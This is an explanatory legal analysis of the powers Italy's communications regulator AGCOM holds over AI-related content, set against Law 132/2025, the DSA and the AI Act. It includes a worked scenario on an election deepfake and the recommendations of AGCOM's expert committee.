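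AGCOM has a reasonable claim to a place on Italy's list of bodies that protect fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes freedom of expression and media pluralism. If AGCOM were listed, the June draft would also require the market surveillance authorities, including ACN, to arrange practical cooperation and information-sharing with it. But neither Article 20 of the law nor the explanatory report's account of that duty identifies AGCOM as one of these bodies.

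Article 77 would be of little benefit to AGCOM in any case, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the AI that concerns AGCOM most, such as deepfake generators and the algorithms that rank posts, is generally not on the high-risk list. However, the list does include systems meant to influence elections. AGCOM enforces the rules on fair media access for political parties, so it could have good reason to request the documents of a campaign tool that the Garante supervises.

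### Powers that the saving clause leaves out

A broadcaster or website facing an AGCOM case about AI-made content might argue that the clause protects only AGCOM's Digital Services Act powers. It could say that because Parliament qualified AGCOM's powers but not the Garante's, Parliament must have meant to leave AGCOM's other powers unprotected.

The argument that Law 132/2025 repealed AGCOM's media and copyright powers is weak. Those powers come from other laws, and under Italy's general rules on legislation a later law repeals an earlier one only expressly, by contradicting it, or by regulating the whole subject anew. Law 132/2025 does not expressly repeal AGCOM's powers, and giving ACN supervision of AI systems does not contradict AGCOM's supervision of what broadcasters transmit. It is also hard to maintain that the law regulates the whole subject of AI-made content anew, because the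 Senate deleted the article that dealt with it.

The experience of AGCM, the competition authority, also suggests that the law left existing powers in place. The saving clause does not mention AGCM, yet Valentino lists its DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova decisions between December 2025 and April 2026 and a new investigation of Microsoft in June 2026, all after Parliament passed the law. AGCOM's media and copyright powers are therefore almost certainly intact, though an express mention would have saved it from having to argue the point.

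A bill on election deepfakes would have given AGCOM new powers. A parliamentary committee warned that these could conflict with the powers of AgID and ACN under Article 20, and with those of the EU's AI Office, in an opinion published by Deputati PD, the Democratic Party's group in the Chamber. Other bills that give AGCOM an AI-specific task will probably meet the same objection unless Parliament amends Article 20 or spells out how the new task fits with ACN's.

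## What AGCOM can do about AI with its existing powers

AGCOM has no power over AI systems themselves, but it can act against much of what people and companies do with them. In his 2026 annual speech, AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, called the Digital Services Act (DSA) a practical tool for many AI questions because it deals with the services that citizens receive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by AGCOM's committee of outside experts, similarly describes AgID and ACN as dealing mainly with how companies design AI systems, and AGCOM with the services that use them.

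### Where the DSA ends and the AI Act begins

The division between the AI Act as the law on design and the DSA as the law on services is rough. The DSA also regulates the design of recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts a user sees. It requires platforms to explain the main criteria their algorithms use. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling, assess the algorithm's effects on elections and minors, and change it if necessary. The AI Act requires very little of these algorithms, because they are generally not on its high-risk list and its ban on manipulative techniques covers only those that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

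Under the DSA, a platform that removes a user's post must tell them whether software made the decision, and it may not let software alone decide an appeal. The AI Act has no special rules for ordinary moderation software.

Giovanni Boccia Artieri, a member of AGCOM's committee, calls the formula "AI Act upstream, DSA downstream" useful but simplified. Looking at what a company does is a more reliable way to tell which law applies. The AI Act mainly binds companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally, while the DSA binds companies that carry or host other people's content. A social network that builds its own recommendation algorithm does both, so both laws apply to it. If the network is small and Italian, AGCOM supervises it under the DSA and ACN supervises it under the AI Act.

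Giovanna de Minico, the constitutional lawyer who wrote the committee's chapter on AGCOM's powers, starts from the principle that a public authority has only the powers a law gives it. No law gives AGCOM power over AI. But the DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, whatever its form, so AGCOM can treat a post written by a machine like one written by a person. In her view, AGCOM doesn't need a theory of implied powers to do this, because it is only using its ordinary powers.

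Her argument works well for content that is already illegal, such as an advert for counterfeit goods. It works less well for disinformation, which she also lists, because a false claim about a candidate's tax plans is usually lawful. Her argument is also doubtful for stand-alone chatbots, because the DSA covers services that carry or store information from their users, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model.

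### Platforms

As Digital Services Coordinator, AGCOM supervises online platforms, hosting companies and other intermediaries whose main EU establishment is in Italy. It can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to end a breach, and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. AGCOM could clearly act against an Italian video site that concealed how its algorithm ranks videos, unless the company was small enough to be exempt from the duty to disclose this.

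Few of the platforms that Italians use most are based in Italy. AGCOM received about 170 DSA complaints in 2025, all about platforms based abroad. Many alleged that platforms had taken disproportionate measures or failed to give explanations. When a platform is based abroad, AGCOM assesses the complaint and, if it has merit, forwards it with an opinion to the regulator in the platform's home country. Lasorella told Parliament that almost none of these referrals had produced a significant result.

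AGCOM can also order foreign platforms to act against illegal content or to supply information. The DSA sets only the form of such orders, so AGCOM needs another law, such as copyright law, for the power to issue them. It issued two orders against illegal content and four for information in 2025.

The European Commission is the main supervisor of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only the Commission can enforce their duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and media pluralism. It can also take over cases about their other DSA duties. AGCOM contributes through the board of national coordinators and can ask the Commission to examine a platform.

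On 29 April 2026, AGCOM asked the European Commission to act on Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer search queries with AI-written summaries. The request followed a complaint from FIEG, the Italian newspaper publishers' federation. AGCOM argued that using journalism in these summaries without adequate consent or payment takes readers away from newspaper sites and could be a systemic risk to pluralism. Germany's Digital Services Coordinator made a similar request. Although media pluralism is one of AGCOM's founding tasks, it could only ask the Commission to act against Google's search engine.

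The 2026 amendments to the AI Act moved more enforcement to Brussels. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems integrated into very large platforms or search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers from 2 August 2026. The exceptions listed in CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* include policing, border control, the courts, financial firms and some other high-risk uses.

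The amendments took work from ACN and none from AGCOM, which had no powers under the AI Act. But the Commission is now the main supervisor of very large platforms' recommendation algorithms under both laws, and neither Italian authority has much of a role there. Andrea Renda, who wrote the committee's conclusions while the amendments were still a proposal, thought this centralisation would make it more urgent for AGCOM to become a credible partner of the AI Office.

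### Broadcasters and video-sharing services

AGCOM's powers are much stronger in television and radio. The audiovisual code requires broadcasters under Italian jurisdiction to present facts truthfully, and it forbids techniques that manipulate news content in ways viewers cannot recognise. That ban is older than generative AI but fits a deepfake in a news bulletin very well. AGCOM can order a channel to comply and fine it if it does not.

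The code does not require a channel to label harmless AI content, such as a synthetic voice reading the weather. AGCOM has had no special power to demand such labels since the Senate deleted the labelling article from the AI bill.

Video-sharing services based in Italy come under the same code. If a service is based in another EU country, AGCOM can restrict particular videos aimed at the Italian public, but only to protect minors or consumers or to combat incitement to hatred. A video that makes false claims about a candidate in civil language meets none of these conditions. On 7 April 2026 the Lazio administrative court accepted that AGCOM may regulate services based elsewhere in the EU when it upheld AGCOM's age checks for pornography sites. AGCOM must still follow the procedures in the EU's e-commerce directive.

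In July 2025 AGCOM updated its guidelines for influencers and introduced a code of conduct for them. De Minico thinks the rules on hidden advertising would let AGCOM act against automated influencer marketing too.

### Media pluralism

The audiovisual code also lets AGCOM examine whether a company's market power harms pluralism, and take measures if it does. AGCOM has defined 14 markets for this purpose, including search engines, social networks and video-sharing platforms. The wider communications sector was worth €20.4 billion in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 11.8% of it, second only to the state broadcaster RAI.

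This power concerns a company's position in the market, so AGCOM cannot use it to make a chatbot cite more newspapers. Some of the measurements are also outdated. The limits on newspaper ownership are still based on printed copies, and AGCOM has repeatedly asked for new criteria.

### Political advertising and election coverage

Law 28/2000 requires broadcasters to give political parties fair access to airtime, a principle Italians call *par condicio*. AGCOM can order a channel to correct an imbalance during a campaign, whether or not AI contributed to it. In the 2026 referendum campaign, it monitored how visible politicians were in television news programmes as well as how long they spoke. Parliament wrote the law mainly for television and radio, so the law does not cover how a platform's algorithm promotes one candidate over another. AGCOM has asked for a reform that takes account of digital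 media, but Parliament has not passed one.

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 requires paid political adverts, online and offline, to carry a label and the sponsor's name, whether or not AI was used to make them. The Garante supervises the use of personal data to target voters. AGCOM's committee is inconsistent about who supervises online intermediaries. It treats AGCOM as already designated in one passage, but lists the national act as pending in a table on the next page. Even if designated, AGCOM would have to leave the supervision of very large platforms to the Commission. De Minico criticises the regulation because it neither limits the amount of advertising nor bans emotional manipulation.

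### Online copyright

AGCOM can order internet providers to block websites that distribute pirated works, and its Piracy Shield platform speeds up the blocking of illegal live broadcasts. Its orders can also bind search engines, VPN services and public DNS providers, even those based abroad. Over the year covered by Lasorella's speech, AGCOM blocked 50,990 domain names and 6,657 IP addresses, and it fined the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare €14.2 million for ignoring an order. Cloudflare has appealed. AGCOM could use the same powers against a site offering pirated films with AI dubbing.

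Law 132/2025 confirms that copyright protects works made with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort. De Minico suggests that AGCOM could therefore also act against the piracy of such works.

AGCOM's powers over AI companies that train models on protected works without permission are much less clear. EU law allows text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, but the EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided how far this exception covers training models on press content. National courts disagree. A Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that training can involve copying, because the models had memorised protected texts.

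AGCOM also has a promising power to set the amount a platform pays a newspaper publisher for the online use of articles if the two can't agree. Meta challenged the Italian system, and on 12 May 2026 the Court of Justice upheld it, including the platforms' duties to negotiate, to provide the necessary information and not to make a publisher's articles less visible during the talks. Lasorella called the system a possible "starting point" for defining rights and powers over generative AI's use of journalism, which suggests that he does not think the existing power clearly covers that use.

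### Telecoms networks

Under Regulation (EU) 2015/2120, internet providers may not block or slow down particular services, or give some of them priority for commercial reasons. AGCOM can order a provider to stop and can fine it, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI system decided to slow the traffic. AGCOM opened several cases on this subject between 2018 and 2023 and found a breach in some of them.

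The main difficulty is proof. The committee notes that AGCOM lacks automated testing tools and that the burden of proof falls on users, who can hardly tell why a video call is working badly. It recommends the open-source measurement system developed by BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, and already used in Germany.

AGCOM also makes operators block calls from abroad that falsely display an Italian number. Between 19 November and 31 December 2025, operators blocked more than 90 million such calls displaying mobile numbers. The measure works equally well against human callers and cloned voices, but only on calls from abroad. The AI Act treats AI systems that are safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, and ACN supervises them under the Act.

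### Article 50 and the labelling of synthetic content

Article 50 of the AI Act divides the labelling of AI-made content between the companies that build AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, sound and text their systems generate, identifying them as artificial. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for obvious satire or fiction. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most newspapers can therefore avoid the label by having an editor check the article.

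The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that the duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The extra time for marking the output of older systems ended on 2 December. People must receive the information clearly and no later than when they first see the content. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* describes the voluntary code of practice as the only EU-wide framework that the Commission has endorsed for showing compliance with the marking and labelling duties, and warns that companies that do not sign may face closer scrutiny.

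Market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50. In Italy that generally means ACN, except for the systems the AI Office now supervises. AGCOM cannot fine a broadcaster for breaching Article 50, even though it supervises everything else the broadcaster transmits. The committee recommends setting standards for the format, position and language of the labels, but AGCOM could only issue them as advice or agree them with ACN.

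### A deepfake in an election campaign

Ten days before a general election, a deepfake video appears in which a party leader admits to taking bribes. Someone made it with a commercial video generator and posted it on a very large platform, and a national television channel then showed it in a talk programme as if it were real.

ACN can act against the company that made the video generator if the generator did not put a machine-readable mark in the video. If the company built the generator on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office acts instead. If the poster removed the mark, the company has probably not broken Article 50. AGCOM has no power over the company in any of these cases.

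The legal consequences depend on who posted the deepfake. A party's communications team counts as a deployer and should have disclosed that the video was a deepfake, so ACN could fine it. A supporter posting in a personal capacity is not a deployer, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so neither ACN nor AGCOM can fine them under Article 50. Prosecutors may still bring a case, because Law 132/2025 made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause someone unjust harm by spreading a convincing AI-made fake of them without their consent. The Garante could also act, since the politician's face and voice are personal data. If the party had paid to promote the video, the rules on political advertising would apply as well.

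The Commission can examine whether the platform did enough about the risk that deepfakes pose to elections. The DSA lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way for very large platforms to reduce that risk. Such an investigation will take more than ten days, so it is quicker for the politician to report the video to the platform as illegal. A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can become liable for it. AGCOM can alert the Commission and the platform. It can order removal only if another law gives it power over that kind of content, and no general Italian law lets it remove political falsehoods.

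AGCOM has clear authority over the broadcaster. The channel presented a deepfake as fact during a campaign, so AGCOM can apply both the audiovisual code and the rules on fair coverage, and order a correction before the vote. ACN probably has no case, because the channel did not use an AI system to make the deepfake. If the channel's own staff had generated the video, ACN could act over the missing label and AGCOM over the false report, and the two would have to coordinate under the general duty to cooperate.

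If a private supporter had posted a misleading but lawful video, such as a synthetic scene of the leader yawning through a speech on pensions, perhaps no authority could order its removal. The platform could still take it down under its own rules.

Speed matters more than these legal distinctions. Before Slovakia's election in September 2023, fact-checkers took 18 hours to debunk a fake recording of a party leader. With an Italian general election due in 2027, Andrea Imperiali, another member of AGCOM's committee, recommends a task force of AGCOM, the postal police and the platforms that works around the clock during campaigns. Imperiali also recommends agreements to remove political deepfakes within two hours of a report. AGCOM cannot impose such a deadline on foreign platforms, so they would have to agree to it. Two hours is also very little time to tell a deepfake from satire or from a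 genuine but embarrassing recording.

### The committee's recommendations

AGCOM created the committee in January 2024 as an advisory body, and AGCOM's governing council decides what to do with its proposals. The committee listed thirty effects of AI on digital services and the media alone, including deepfakes, newspapers losing readers to AI summaries, and political microtargeting.

Several of the committee's main recommendations require only money and staff. It wants AGCOM to hire data scientists and AI auditors, use AI tools in its own supervision, and set up a permanent observatory that reports every quarter on matters such as the diversity of the content that algorithms promote. It also wants AGCOM to sign written agreements with AgID, ACN, the Garante and the competition authority (AGCM), under which each would tell the others when it opens a case about an AI system. These agreements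 would give AGCOM much of the information it hoped to get from a seat on the coordination committee. They are probably the most useful of the proposals, and they need no new law.

Other proposals go further than AGCOM's powers allow. The committee wants AGCOM to "activate" the fines in the DSA and the AI Act, because those in AGCOM's founding law, Law 249/1997, are too low to deter large companies. AGCOM can already impose DSA fines on companies within its jurisdiction, but it cannot impose AI Act fines. The committee acknowledges that only Parliament can raise the fines in Law 249/1997. The proposed AGCOM sandbox for AI in communications, with temporary exemptions from ordinary rules, would also need a legal basis, or at least the cooperation of AgID and ACN, which run the national sandbox.

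### The working group on pluralism and copyright

AGCOM's *Delibera n. 127/26/CONS* (27 May 2026) set up a working group on platforms that use AI. AGCOM invited social networks, search engines, press publishers and media associations. Google, FIEG and FISC, the federation of Catholic weeklies, had already asked to take part.

The members are to exchange data and agree on good practice in four areas: use of and payment for press content, publishers' opt-outs from text and data mining, how platforms select news, and detection of AI-related disinformation. AGCOM's council must receive a progress report at least every six months. AGCOM keeps its regulatory and sanctioning powers and may adopt measures in light of the group's work.

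Lasorella said the group would first meet the day after his speech. He described its work as voluntary, since most of the relevant powers are European, and said that even partial solutions would be welcome. Google has some reason to negotiate now that the Court of Justice has upheld AGCOM's power to set payments for press articles, but it can also wait as long as the law on AI training is unsettled. In 2017, AGCOM created a similar group on pluralism and the accuracy of news on digital platforms, which published a technical report on disinformation strategies a year later.
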